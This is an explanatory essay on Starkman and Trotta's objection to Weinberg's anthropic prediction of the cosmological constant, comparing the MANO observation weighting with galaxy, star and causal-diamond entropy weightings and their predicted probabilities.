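# Starkman and Trotta's objection to Weinberg's anthropic prediction of the cosmological constant

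## How did Weinberg get a prediction for the cosmological constant from the existence of observers?

The cosmological constant, Λ, is the energy density of empty space. A positive Λ speeds up the expansion of the universe. Expansion dilutes matter but not Λ, because each new volume of space contains the same amount of energy. In 1998 astronomers found from the brightness of distant exploding stars that the expansion is accelerating. The physicist Steven Weinberg had argued in 1987 that Λ cannot be much larger than a certain value in any universe that contains observers, because galaxies would not form if it were. Later authors turned his limit into a probability distribution for the value that a typical observer measures, and the value we measure fits it fairly well. In 2006 the cosmologists Glenn Starkman and Roberto Trotta objected in *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Λ* that the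 distribution depends on how one weights the universes, and that another weighting makes our value very improbable.

### Why the value is a puzzle

Physicists often write the cosmological constant, Λ, as a density, ρ_Λ. In Planck units, which set the speed of light, Newton's gravitational constant and the reduced Planck constant to 1, one would expect a density of order 1. *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle* (Bousso, Harnik and colleagues, 2007) gives the measured value as about 1.25 × 10⁻¹²³. In *The Cosmological Constant Problems* (2000), Weinberg explained that some contributions to the vacuum energy, such as those from fluctuations of the gravitational field, are about 120 orders of magnitude too large. Contributions that nobody can calculate might cancel them, but the cancellation would have to be accurate to 120 decimal places without being exact.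 Weinberg's second problem was why the remainder is about as large as the density of matter today, although the density of matter has fallen since the Big Bang and Λ has not changed.

In a 1989 review article, Weinberg had already shown that one remedy, a field that adjusts itself until the vacuum energy vanishes, needs fine-tuning as mysterious as the original problem. The anthropic explanation supposes that Λ takes different values in a great many universes, or distant regions of one universe, instead of having a single value that can be derived. Nobody is around to measure most of these values. The explanation works only if the other universes or regions exist. Weinberg compared it with the Earth's distance from the Sun, which just suits liquid water. That would be amazing if the Earth were the only planet, but it is common sense if there are vast numbers of planets.

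### The 1987 bound

Matter in the early universe was spread almost evenly, with some regions slightly denser than their surroundings. Gravity slows the expansion of a dense region more than that of its neighbors, until the region stops expanding and collapses, which is how galaxies form. Meanwhile, the average density of matter drops as space expands, while ρ_Λ stays the same and eventually becomes the larger of the two. The expansion then accelerates and no more regions collapse, though those that already have hold together. A universe therefore contains galaxies only if some form before ρ_Λ exceeds the density of matter, which limits ρ_Λ to roughly the density of matter at the time when the earliest galaxies form.

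For a single spherical region the condition is

ρ_Λ < (500/729) ρ_R δ³

where ρ_R is the average density of matter at recombination (when atoms first formed, some 380,000 years after the Big Bang) and δ is the fraction by which the region exceeds that average. Because of the cube, a region twice as overdense can withstand eight times as much Λ.

Light from a galaxy at redshift z set out when matter was (1 + z)³ times as dense as it is now. Weinberg used a redshift of about 4.5, which gives a factor of 166, and the details of the collapse raise the limit by a further factor of about three. Negative values have a limit too, because a negative Λ makes the universe recollapse, and life needs time. As Bousso and colleagues restate the result, observers can exist only where

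−1 < ρ_Λ/ρ_m < 550

with ρ_m the present density of matter in our universe. The measured ratio is about 2.3.

This is far better than an error of 120 orders of magnitude, but Weinberg called it "not good enough". If all positive values up to 550 are equally likely, the chance of one as small as ours is 2.3/550, or about 0.4%. Astronomers have since found dwarf galaxies at redshifts near 10, which raises the upper limit to about 5000 and lowers the chance to 0.05%.

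### From a bound to a probability

That 0.4% gives a universe with a single galaxy the same weight as a universe with billions. In 1995 the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin, in *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, proposed treating our civilization as a random pick from all the civilizations in all the universes, which he called the principle of mediocrity. A randomly picked civilization is probably in a universe with many civilizations, and so in one where galaxies form easily. He estimated that Λ should make up no more than about 90% of the critical density (the total density that makes space flat), and probably not much less. The measured share is about 70%.

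Weinberg and his collaborators make two separate arguments, as the physicist Lee Smolin, a critic of the approach, rightly insists in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* (2004). The first derives a bound on the cosmological constant from only the fact that observers exist, while the second derives a probability and requires an assumption about which observer we are likely to be.

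A thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) isolates that assumption. A dungeon holds 100 prisoners in separate cells. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red; the prisoners know this but cannot see the color of their own cell. Each should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, and if they all bet on blue, 90 win. The *reference class* is the set of observers from which one treats oneself as a random draw, here the 100 prisoners. *Typicality* is the assumption that one is a random draw from that class. For Λ, the prisoners correspond to observers in different universes, and the cell color corresponds to the value of Λ they measure. In *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), Garriga and Vilenkin define the class as all human-like observers who make independent measurements of Λ in regions where every other constant matches ours.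 They also point out that Bostrom's general rule does not specify how to choose the class.

In Starkman and Trotta's notation the calculation is a multiplication:

f_obs(Λ) = f(Λ) × f_sel(Λ)

The first factor, f, is the *prior*, the distribution of Λ across universes before accounting for observers. The second, f_sel, is the *weighting*, or how much each universe counts. Their product, rescaled to total 1, gives the probability that a random observer measures a particular Λ. If universes with a large Λ are ten times as common as those with a small Λ, but each holds a hundredth as many observers, an observer is ten times as likely to measure the small value.

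### The flat prior

We can't yet derive f from a fundamental theory. Weinberg got around this by noting that only its values over a small range of Λ matter. Garriga and Vilenkin estimated in *Anthropic prediction for Λ and the Q catastrophe* (2005) that galaxies can form in only about 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻¹²⁰ of the range over which Λ might vary. Almost any smooth function is nearly constant over so small a range, so f can be treated as *flat* there, with equal probability for equal intervals of Λ.

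The argument would fail if the probability curve for Λ behaved unusually at Λ = 0, because the values that matter are close to zero. In *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* (1998), Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg answered this concern with an analogy to the temperature of Antarctic ice. The distribution of those temperatures must drop to zero at absolute zero and at the melting point, which are physical limits, but nobody expects it to change in any special way at zero degrees Fahrenheit. In known physics, Λ = 0 is like zero degrees Fahrenheit, since it is just the value at which large contributions happen to cancel.

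An alternative is a logarithmic prior, which gives equal probability to every order of magnitude. *Do anthropic arguments really work?* (2022) notes that a flat prior, unlike a logarithmic one, favors larger values of Λ. Garriga and Vilenkin reject the logarithmic prior because Λ is what remains after huge positive and negative terms have nearly canceled. Values ten times smaller need a finer cancellation, so they should be rarer. For example, two numbers picked at random between zero and a million fall within 10 of each other about a tenth as often as within 100. A logarithmic prior would make the two cases comparably common. It also goes to infinity at zero, and the argument from the ice rules out such special behavior there.

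In 1999 Garriga and Vilenkin, in *On likely values of the cosmological constant*, showed that the prior for Λ need not be flat. If what looks like Λ is the energy of a field that changes extremely slowly, and all values of the field are equally probable, then the prior is inversely proportional to the slope of the field's energy curve. If that curve has ripples, like a washboard, the prior can be uneven even within the narrow range of Λ that allows galaxies. In 2000 Weinberg, in *A Priori Probability Distribution of the Cosmological Constant*, replied that the prior stays essentially constant for energy curves of generic form, provided that the curves are flat because of how the field is normalized. A flat prior is therefore a reasonable default, though it can fail in particular models. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) still adopts it, and Starkman and Trotta accept it too,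 objecting instead to the selection factor, f_sel.

### Galaxies in place of observers

Nobody can calculate the number of observers in a universe, so Vilenkin, the astronomer George Efstathiou and then Martel and colleagues worked with galaxies. The fraction of matter that ends up in large galaxies became the usual *observer proxy*. Λ has no direct effect on the chemistry of life, and once matter has collapsed into a galaxy, the expansion outside hardly affects it. The number of stars per unit of galactic mass and the number of observers per star should therefore not depend on Λ, and both unknown numbers cancel when one rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Using a fraction also avoids infinite totals in an infinite universe, but only provisionally, because comparing infinite numbers of observers is a separate problem (the measure problem).

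The fraction follows from the condition for collapse. Read the other way round, it requires a region's overdensity to exceed a threshold that grows as the cube root of Λ. Overdensities in the early universe follow a bell curve of width σ, so the fraction of matter that collapses depends on how much of the curve lies beyond the threshold. The complementary error function, erfc, measures this. It falls from 1 at zero to 0.16 at 1 and 0.005 at 2. Combined with a flat prior, it gives the distribution that Garriga and Vilenkin use for positive Λ:

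P(Λ) = (√π/Λ₁) erfc[(Λ/Λ₁)^(1/3)]

Here Λ₁ is twice the density of matter times σ³, where σ is evaluated on the scale of galaxies. They estimate that Λ₁ is about three times the measured Λ.

To see how ordinary our universe is under this distribution, add up the probability from zero to our value. With u = (Λ/Λ₁)^(1/3), the share of observers who measure Λ or less is

1 − (1 + u²)e^(−u²) + √π u³ erfc(u)

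For our universe u³ = 1/3, so u ≈ 0.693. The first two terms together give 0.084 and the last gives 0.193, for a total of 0.278, so about 28% of observers would measure a value no larger than ours. The median observer would measure about 2.6 times our value, and one in seven would measure more than ten times our value. Very small values are also improbable, because a flat prior puts few universes close to zero.

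Before the supernova results, Martel and colleagues had calculated less favorable figures. In their model, 90% of astronomers measure a Λ between 0.02 and 3.7 times the average observed value. If observers need a clump as massive as the bright inner part of a galaxy like the Milky Way, the values of Λ that observations then allowed were 0.01 to 0.04 times the average. In that case, 3% of astronomers measure a Λ below the lower figure and 9% measure one below the upper figure. If observers need the mass of a small group of galaxies, the allowed values were 0.03 to 0.15 times the average, and the percentages are 7% and roughly 24%. After the supernova measurements, Weinberg summarized the calculation as giving a 5% to 12% probability of a Λ that makes up 70% of the critical density or less. He judged our value "a little low, but not implausibly so".

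A 44% increase in σ is enough to lower the 28% to 12%, because Λ₁ grows as σ³ and so triples. The value of σ depends on a guess about the smallest galaxy that can produce observers, since matter is lumpier on small scales. Bousso and colleagues found that if dwarf galaxies of 10⁷ solar masses suffice, our Λ lies nearly three orders of magnitude below the median. At 10⁹ solar masses, roughly what a galaxy may need to hold on to the heavy elements its stars make, the gap still exceeds two orders of magnitude. Even at 10¹² solar masses, about the size of our own galaxy, they put the median at 22 times our value. By the formula above, about 5% of observers would then find a Λ no larger than ours. They saw no evidence that life needs so large a galaxy, so the 28% is near the favorable end of what this method gives.

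The argument could still have failed, which is why its defenders call it a prediction. When it first appeared, counts of distant galaxies suggested a Λ of only about 10% of the critical density, which looked too small for an anthropic explanation. Garriga and Vilenkin work out what one could have predicted in the mid-1990s. Observations then limited ρ_Λ to about four times the density of matter, and the distribution is roughly flat below that limit. One could therefore have said with 95% confidence that ρ_Λ would exceed 0.2 times the density of matter, at a time when most physicists expected it to be zero. The measured value was 2.3 times the density of matter. Martel and colleagues had said that a Λ more than two orders of magnitude below the average would refute the argument. They had also conceded that a likely value could not confirm that other universes exist, since we observe only one.

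All these percentages depend on using galaxies as a proxy for observers and counting each observer equally. Vilenkin noted in a 1995 footnote that one might prefer to weight each civilization by its lifetime or population, and he thought his conclusions would still hold. Starkman and Trotta kept the flat prior but weighted each universe by the maximum number of observations its inhabitants could ever make.

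## How do Starkman and Trotta reach a different answer?

Starkman and Trotta published their objection in *Physical Review Letters* in November 2006. They change very little of the standard calculation apart from the weighting. They keep the flat prior, give every universe the same matter, radiation and density fluctuations as ours, and let only Λ vary. They consider only positive values of Λ. Including zero and negative values could only lower the probability of a Λ as large as ours, so they treat their result as an upper limit.

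Starkman and Trotta count possible observations instead of galaxies, and only about 1 in 100,000 of these would yield a Λ at least as large as ours. Under the galaxy weighting that Garriga and Vilenkin use, 72% of observers would find a Λ that large.

### The case against counting galaxies

Starkman and Trotta give two reasons against using the number density of galaxies as a stand-in for observers. The density changes with time, so somebody has to choose when to count. It also ignores how long galaxies last, so a galaxy in a universe that recollapses after a billion years counts as much as one that survives for trillions of years.

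Garriga and Vilenkin use the fraction of matter that ever ends up in galaxies. The first complaint is weaker against this fraction, because calculating it doesn't require choosing a particular moment, but the second still applies. The recollapsing universe is an odd example, though, since a spatially flat universe with a positive Λ never recollapses. The universes that Starkman and Trotta compare differ instead in how much a civilization can do before it runs out of energy.

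Starkman and Trotta call their own weighting MANO, for "Maximum Allowed Number of Observations". It is the number of observers multiplied by the largest number of observations each could make over the entire life of the universe. Their reason is that people will measure a value of Λ more often if it allows more measurements. Hal Finney, discussing the letter on an internet mailing list in July 2006, contrasted counting observers with counting "observer-moments", which counts a long-lived observer many times.

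### What limits the number of observations

The physics comes from earlier work on whether life can last forever. The physicist Freeman Dyson had proposed that a civilization in an ever-expanding universe could survive indefinitely on a finite supply of energy by living more slowly as space cooled and hibernating for longer and longer periods. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, showed that this strategy fails if Λ is positive, because the energy within reach is finite and space never cools below a certain temperature.

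The energy is finite because accelerating expansion carries matter beyond each observer's horizon away too fast for anything to ever reach it. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagined a civilization that sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon is close enough for the round trip, and the radiation loses seven-eighths of its energy to the expansion of space on the way back. The civilization therefore collects at most 1/64 of the energy inside its horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules in our universe. Starkman and Trotta drop such numerical factors and keep only the dependence on Λ.

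The minimum temperature is the *de Sitter temperature*. A horizon of this kind gives off faint radiation, much as a black hole does, and in our universe it will keep space a few times 10⁻³⁰ of a degree above absolute zero. A refrigerator could cool a machine further, but it would use more energy than the colder machine saved. Processing one bit of information at temperature T costs an energy of at least about kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so a thrifty civilization stores its energy and waits until space is as cold as it will ever be. In our universe that takes about a trillion years. The number of observations it can then make is at most

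N_max = E_max / kT_dS

where E_max is the energy collected and T_dS the de Sitter temperature. Krauss and Starkman put the limit for our universe at 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

E_max and the de Sitter temperature both depend on Λ. Let R be the value of Λ in another universe divided by its value in ours. The radius of the horizon varies as R^(−1/2), so its volume varies as R^(−3/2). Acceleration begins when the density of matter has fallen to roughly ρ_Λ, which is proportional to R. The amount of matter within reach is the volume times the density, so E_max varies as R^(−1/2) when R is small. The de Sitter temperature varies as R^(1/2). The number of possible observations is proportional to E_max divided by the temperature, so it varies as 1/R. Among universes with a very small Λ, inhabitants of one with a hundredth of another's Λ can gather ten times the energy and work at a tenth of the temperature,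 so they can make a hundred times as many observations.

This cancels the effect of the flat prior. A flat prior puts ten times as many universes between R = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ as between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, but each of them gets about a tenth of the weight. For small Λ, every order of magnitude is therefore about equally likely. Garriga and Vilenkin had rejected a prior with this property, but here the weighting produces the same property from a flat prior.

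At larger R the weight falls faster than 1/R, because observers take time to appear. If Λ is large, the expansion has carried most of the matter out of reach by the time they start collecting energy. Starkman and Trotta call this time τ and measure it in units of 13.7 billion years, the age of our universe. For τ = 1, their formulas give a universe with a tenth of our Λ about 76 times the weight of ours, and a universe with ten times our Λ about 1/3000 the weight of ours.

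### From weights to a probability

To get a probability from these weights, one adds them up on either side of R = 1. In the letter's units, the weight is about 54/R for small R. Adding that up from a smallest value R_min to 1 gives 54 × ln(1/R_min), which grows without limit as R_min approaches zero. The calculation therefore needs a smallest Λ.

Starkman and Trotta take a smallest positive Λ from string theory, a candidate for a fundamental theory of physics, which seems to allow about 10⁵⁰⁰ kinds of empty space, each with its own Λ. Bousso and colleagues note that if N values are scattered at random over a range of order 1 in Planck units, the average gap between them is about 1/N. With 10⁵⁰⁰ values, the smallest positive Λ is about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁷⁷ of ours. The natural logarithm of 10³⁷⁷ is 868, so the weight below R = 1 is about 54 × 868 ≈ 47,000. The corresponding formula for large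 R gives a weight above R = 1 of only about 0.36. The ratio of the weight above to the weight below is about 8 × 10⁻⁶. Starkman and Trotta's full numerical calculation gives 9 × 10⁻⁶.

If observers appear when the universe is a tenth of its present age (τ = 0.1), the probability rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴, which Starkman and Trotta regard as very optimistic. For τ = 10 they give 4 × 10⁻¹². Integrating their formulas directly gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead, but the difference does not affect their argument.

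Under MANO, our Λ is improbable because it is too large. MANO can account for the original puzzle of why Λ is so much smaller than 1 in Planck units, since it favors tiny values more strongly than counting galaxies does. Maor, Krauss and Starkman (2007), in *Anthropics and Myopics*, seem to overlook this when they take 10⁻⁵ from "a certain weighing scheme" as the probability that observers like us find a Λ between −100 and +100 times the critical density. MANO would make that probability almost 1, because the tiny values it favors all lie within that range.

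### How much rests on the smallest Λ

Half of the total weight lies below about R = 10⁻¹⁹⁰, where nobody has evidence about which values exist. A flat prior is also harder to justify if the smallest Λ is 10⁻³⁷⁷ of the observed value. If the gaps between values are about that size, the lowest order of magnitude contains only about nine kinds of empty space, yet it has as much weight as the next one up, which contains about ninety.

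The table gives the probability for other choices of the smallest Λ, with τ = 1. The values come from new numerical integrations of the formulas in the letter. Only the last row corresponds to a figure that Starkman and Trotta published.

| Smallest Λ, as a fraction of ours | Share of observations that find a Λ at least as large as ours |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 6% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.6% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.14% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.0035% |
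| 10⁻³⁷⁷ | 0.0009% |

The assumption about string theory accounts for a factor of about 650 between the second row and the last. Without it, our value would still look unlikely. Even if no universe had a Λ below a thousandth of ours, the probability would be 0.6%, close to the 0.4% from Weinberg's original bound. If Λ could be arbitrarily close to zero, the probability of a value like ours would be zero.

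### Civilizations with neighbors

All of these figures assume that observers are rare. In this *rare-observer limit*, each region that a civilization could ever exploit contains at most one civilization, which has all the region's energy to itself. Starkman and Trotta use "observer" to mean a group that acts together, so a populous civilization counts as one.

They say that in this limit the prediction does not depend on how common observers are, so they ignore the number of observers and count only the observations each can make. That is correct if observers are equally common in every universe. If their number instead follows the fraction of matter in galaxies, as in the standard calculation, universes with a large Λ also have fewer observers, and the probability of a Λ as large as ours falls by a further factor of three or four.

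A more serious difficulty is that the limit must hold in every universe that contributes to the total. In a universe with R = 10⁻³⁷⁷, a civilization could use roughly 10¹⁹⁰ times as much matter as we could. For it to have no rivals, civilizations would have to be so rare that only one in every 10¹⁹⁰ regions the size of the one we can reach contained any.

If civilizations are more common than that, then below some value of Λ their regions overlap and they have to share the energy. Starkman and Trotta's formula for the energy includes a cap for this case, but they then set it aside. With the cap, a smaller Λ lowers the temperature but no longer brings a civilization more energy, so the weight grows as 1/√R instead of 1/R. The total then stays finite down to Λ = 0, and the smallest values of Λ hardly affect the answer. If there is one civilization for every region the size of the one within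 our reach, integrating the capped formula shows that about 22% of observations would find a Λ at least as large as ours, which is unremarkable. With one civilization per million such regions, the figure is about 0.06%.

Starkman and Trotta doubt that civilizations would share so peacefully. They write that human competition for resources has never ended in an agreement to use them as sparingly as possible, and expect rivals to squander much of the energy in wars until only one rival is left. But war can't create energy, so the total number of observations still can't grow faster than 1/√R as Λ approaches zero. Their companion paper, *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, mentions the possibility that all observers agree to use only local resources, but objects that any such assumption would be strong and effectively impossible to test.

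That reply supports their general case but weakens their number, because the probability ranges from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5 depending on how common civilizations are, which nobody knows. Anyone who thinks MANO is the right weighting therefore has no firm prediction for Λ either.

### What counts as an observation

In the companion paper, Trotta and Starkman restate the argument in terms of the reference class, asking what exactly counts as an observer. They ask whether the ancient Egyptians count separately from us, and whether future generations do if we can hand our measurements down to them. A whole civilization might be a single observer, and it might count again if it forgets what it knew. Each answer weights universes differently. MANO is one possible answer, which counts observations rather than people.

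Trotta and Starkman count any physical process that involves the value of Λ as an observation, including looking it up in old records or telling one's children. They use this definition to answer the objection that nobody needs to measure Λ more than a few times, since a civilization would find it hard to stop observing Λ in this broad sense. It would also have a practical reason to keep checking, because if the energy of empty space turned out to be falling, the minimum temperature would fall with it and the civilization could make its energy last longer.

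Starkman and Trotta also say their result does not require a civilization to use all its resources to measure Λ. The share it uses can be any fraction, however small, as long as it is the same in every universe, because it then cancels out.

Their result depends mostly on an assumption in this second answer, that a fixed share of the energy goes to observations, so the number of observations grows in proportion to the available resources. A lone civilization could make at most about 10¹²⁰ observations in our universe, and nearly 10⁵⁰⁰ in the universe with the smallest Λ. If every civilization instead made the same number of observations and then stopped, a small Λ would lose this advantage. Starkman and Trotta acknowledge in the letter that weighting by observations would then be identical to weighting by observers. In the companion paper they accept that observing once and never again may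 be a perfectly reasonable strategy, and add that nobody can predict the psychology of all intelligent civilizations from first principles.

Our observation of Λ would also be very unusual under MANO because of its timing, whatever value we had found. Trotta and Starkman assume that a civilization makes no observations of Λ until space has cooled to the de Sitter temperature. Taken literally, this assumption excludes the 1998 measurements, which astronomers made about a trillion years too early. Even if we include them, nearly all the observations that MANO counts take place in a cold and almost empty universe. The improbability of our observation under MANO therefore isn't due to the value of Λ alone.

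### Whether one rival weighting is enough

Starkman and Trotta say only that MANO is "certainly no worse" than the usual weighting, not that it is correct. They conclude that, without a fundamental reason to prefer one weighting, anthropic reasoning cannot explain the value of Λ and probably cannot explain any other constant. Trotta (2007) makes the stronger claim, in the talk abstract *What's the trouble with the anthropic principle?*, that the different weightings are "equally legitimate".

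MANO shows that the prediction depends on the weighting. Vilenkin had expected his conclusions to hold under a weighting by lifetime, but MANO, which is a similar weighting, can overturn them. This single example doesn't show that all weightings are equally good. For that, MANO would have to be as defensible as counting galaxies. Two of its weaknesses are that it counts the observations a civilization could make instead of those it is likely to make, and that it gives almost no weight to observers at our stage of history.

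Mersini-Houghton and Adams (2008) reach a similar result with a different weighting. In *Limitations of anthropic predictions for the cosmological constant Λ*, they count the observers present at a random moment in the whole history of a universe, including its infinite future. With any positive Λ, the observers eventually die out and no new ones can arise, so a random moment almost certainly contains none. They conclude that this way of counting predicts Λ = 0. This gives Starkman and Trotta only limited support, because in both calculations the distant future outweighs everything else. That feature is what makes MANO questionable, and someone who rejects it can reject both calculations. Other weightings don't share it, and the one Bousso and colleagues base on entropy production makes our Λ quite ordinary.

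Starkman and Trotta's strongest point is that defenders of the standard argument must justify how they count observers. The argument justifies using galaxies to estimate the number of observers, but not counting each observer once, regardless of how long it lives or how often it makes observations. Until someone justifies that choice, the 28% from the standard calculation is conditional on it, as Starkman and Trotta rightly say. Their claim that anthropic reasoning *cannot* explain Λ would require that nobody could ever justify the choice, and the letter contains no argument for that.

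Starkman and Trotta both expressed doubts about how to weight universes when interviewed for *Cosmologists expose flaws in anthropic reasoning* (2006), a news article about the letter. Starkman doubted that a correct weighting exists, and thought that if one does, physicists are unlikely to identify it for a very long time. Trotta said that anyone looking for it should start with the principles of probability, treated as an extension of logic, and work toward a physical prediction. *The fate of baryons in counterfactual universes* (2022) still called the choice "a thorny issue" and asked whether ants are cosmological observers. It weighted universes by how efficiently they turn matter into stars.

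## What do other ways of weighting universes predict?

Most other weightings count something that physicists can calculate, such as stars or heat, as a stand-in for observers. The typical Λ they predict ranges from less than a tenth of the value we observe to nearly a thousand times it. Much of this spread comes from the choice of which region of space to count in, rather than the choice of stand-in, and nobody knows which region is right in an infinite multiverse.

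### Observers per baryon

The standard calculation counts observers per unit of matter. Ordinary matter consists mostly of baryons (protons and neutrons), so Bousso and colleagues call this weighting by "observers per baryon". They find that our Λ is 1.8 standard deviations below the median if observers need a galaxy of 10¹² solar masses, 2.9 if 10⁹ is enough and 3.5 if 10⁷ is. These distributions have a long tail toward small values, so such gaps are less improbable than they would be for a bell curve. By the erfc formula, the chance of a Λ no larger than ours falls from 5% in the first case to roughly 1% and 0.2% in the other two.

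Bousso and colleagues also object to dividing by baryons. An infinite universe contains infinitely many observers even if only a tiny share of its baryons ends up in them, so it is unclear why a smaller share should make it less likely that anyone observes that universe. Counting per photon would give a different answer wherever the ratio of baryons to photons differs from ours, and some universes may have no particles that correspond to baryons. The choice of particle makes no difference if only Λ varies, but the objection about infinity still applies.

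### Entropy within reach

Their alternative, the *causal entropic principle*, assumes that only one causally connected region, called a *causal diamond*, counts, and that the number of observations in it is proportional to the entropy that matter produces there. The diamond consists of every place and time that a signal could reach from one point at the start of the hot Big Bang, and from which a reply could still get back to an observer who stayed at that point. It contains little matter at first, because light has not had time to travel far. At late times it is nearly empty, because the accelerating expansion has carried the matter out of reach.

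The restriction to one region comes from black hole physics. If black holes preserve information, the same quantum state seems to exist both inside the hole and in the radiation outside, which quantum mechanics forbids. No single observer can see both copies, so physicists can avoid the contradiction by describing only what one observer can reach. Bousso and colleagues apply the same restriction to the whole universe.

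Bousso and colleagues count entropy because observers everywhere have to obey thermodynamics, using energy and giving off heat. The entropy produced is roughly the energy released divided by the temperature at which it is radiated, which is about the number of photons. In our universe, most of this entropy comes from dust, which absorbs about half of all starlight and re-emits the energy as infrared radiation, with more than 100 infrared photons for each photon of starlight. Bousso and colleagues leave out the enormous entropy of the cosmological horizon because they see no connection between it and observers.

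Suppose first that matter produced entropy at a constant rate forever. The total entropy produced within the diamond would then be proportional to 1/Λ, because a smaller Λ makes the diamond larger and longer-lived. With a flat prior, every order of magnitude of Λ would be equally likely, as under MANO when Λ is small.

But the rate of entropy production changes as stars form and burn out, peaking 2 to 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang. The diamond holds the most matter at a time proportional to 1/√Λ, which in our universe is 3.9 billion years. With 100 times our Λ, it would be 390 million years, and the diamond would have lost nearly all its matter before most stars formed. With a hundredth of our Λ, the diamond would be larger, but most of the extra volume would come after entropy production had peaked, and a flat prior makes such universes rare. The most likely Λ is the one that makes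 the two times equal, between 1.2 and 3.8 times ours.

The full calculation uses two published estimates of how star formation has changed over time. One gives a median of 4.5 times our Λ, with 68% of the probability between 0.3 and 46 times. The other gives a median of 1.7 times, with 68% between 0.2 and 11 times. Our value is well within one standard deviation in both cases. The calculation doesn't assume that observers need galaxies. It also doesn't have to assume that they need heavy elements, because a universe without heavy elements would have no dust and would get about a hundredth of the weight.

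MANO also favors a small Λ because it leaves more matter within reach, but it counts the observations a civilization could make with that matter if it waited for space to cool. The causal entropic principle counts the entropy that stars and dust actually produce, nearly all of it in the first 100 billion years and at about 230 K. A joule used at the de Sitter temperature of our universe allows about 10³² times as many operations as a joule used at the temperature of the dust. Because stars release their energy long before space cools that far, lowering Λ further soon adds little entropy, while the number of possible observations under MANO keeps growing.

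The entropic principle shares a weakness with MANO. Almost all the entropy comes from lifeless dust, so the principle works only if observers account for the same share of it, on average, in every universe. MANO similarly requires a fixed share of energy to go into observations. But Bousso and colleagues say their result would hardly change if they kept the causal diamond and estimated the number of observers in a more conventional way, so most of their success comes from the diamond.

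### Counting stars

More recent calculations replace the fraction of matter in galaxies with the fraction of ordinary matter that ever turns into stars. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, do this with an analytic model that estimates how many dark matter clumps (halos) of each mass form and how fast the gas in them cools and makes stars, then adds up the stars over all future time. They vary Λ from zero to 100,000 times its observed value and hold everything else fixed.

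In this model, our universe eventually turns 23% of its ordinary matter into stars, close to the maximum of 27% reached at about a tenth of our Λ. At 100 times our Λ, the fraction is still about 5%, because the halos that do form are denser, so their gas cools faster.

This slow decline counts against the anthropic prediction. A universe with 100 times our Λ makes about a fifth as many stars as ours, but a flat prior puts 100 times as many universes in the order of magnitude around that value as in the one around ours. The median observer measures 539 times our Λ, and only 0.5% of observers measure a value as small as ours. But Λ is proportional to the fourth power of the vacuum's energy scale, and a prior that is flat in that energy scale would raise the 0.5% to 39%. Sorini and colleagues know of no compelling argument for such a prior.

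Simulations that follow the gas directly give less extreme answers. Barnes, Elahi and colleagues (2018), in *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant*, simulated universes with up to 300 times our Λ. They found a median Λ of 45 to 59 times ours, depending on whether observers need heavy elements, and about a 2% chance of a value as small as ours. Extrapolating to larger Λ raises the median to about 200 times ours. Star formation in our universe peaked after 3.5 billion years, but the expansion began to accelerate only after 7.6 billion years, so even a tenfold increase in Λ has little effect on the number of stars.

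Boon Kiat Oh and colleagues used a different simulation code in *The fate of baryons in counterfactual universes*. They got a median of only 8 times our Λ and a 13% chance of a value as small as ours. They consider this acceptable because 95% of their distribution lies between 0.32 and 105 times our value.

The three groups disagree mainly about universes with a large Λ, where nobody can check the models against observations. Raising Λ to 100 times our value reduces the share of matter that becomes stars from 12% to 0.07% in the simulations by Oh and colleagues, but only from 23% to about 5% in the analytic model by Sorini and colleagues. Differences in how long the calculations run explain little of the disagreement. Barnes and colleagues stopped their simulations after 20.7 billion years, and stopping the analytic model at the same point raises its 0.5% only to 0.7%. Sorini and colleagues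 suspect that their model makes too many stars at large Λ because it doesn't explicitly include the heating of gas by giant black holes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Barnes and colleagues include this heating and get 2%, while Oh and colleagues leave it out and get 13%.

Barnes and colleagues then counted the same simulated stars within a causal diamond. The share of observers who measure a Λ no larger than ours rose from about 2% to between 73% and 90%. To find out why, they repeated the calculation with the star formation of a universe without Λ, so that Λ could affect only the size of the diamond. The medians barely changed. The share therefore rose almost entirely because the diamond shrinks as Λ increases, and the effect of Λ on galaxy formation, on which Weinberg's argument rests, hardly matters here.

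Accepting this result therefore depends on accepting the diamond. Sorini and colleagues find the diamond's motivation obscure. They point out that distant galaxies in opposite directions in our sky are out of causal contact with each other, yet both could have observers.

| What is counted | Main assumption | Median Λ, as a multiple of ours | Share of observers with a Λ no larger than ours |
|---|---|---|---|
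| Matter in galaxies (Bousso and colleagues) | Observers need a galaxy of at least 10⁷ to 10¹² solar masses | Nearly 1000 to 22 | About 0.2% to 5% |
| Stars (Sorini and colleagues) | Analytic model of star formation | 539 | 0.5% |
| Stars (Barnes and colleagues) | Simulations up to 300 times our Λ | 45 to 59 | About 2% |
| Stars (Oh and colleagues) | Simulations up to 100 times our Λ | 8 | 13% |
| Entropy in a causal diamond (Bousso and colleagues) | Observations are proportional to entropy | 1.7 to 4.5 | Between 16% and 50% |
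| Stars in a causal diamond (Barnes and colleagues) | Observers appear some time after their stars | 0.17 to 0.65 | 73% to 90% |

For MANO the last column would show 99.999% of observations.

### If other constants vary too

All these calculations vary only Λ, but the size of the density fluctuations in the early universe could also vary across a multiverse. Weinberg's bound on Λ scales with the cube of the fluctuations' size, so doubling them raises the bound eightfold. With a flat prior, universes with doubled fluctuations would contain about eight times as many observers in total, and most of those observers would measure a larger Λ than we do. Bousso and colleagues conclude that weighting by observers per baryon would make our values of both quantities exceedingly unlikely. This qualitative argument would fail if universes with large fluctuations were rare enough to offset their additional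 observers.

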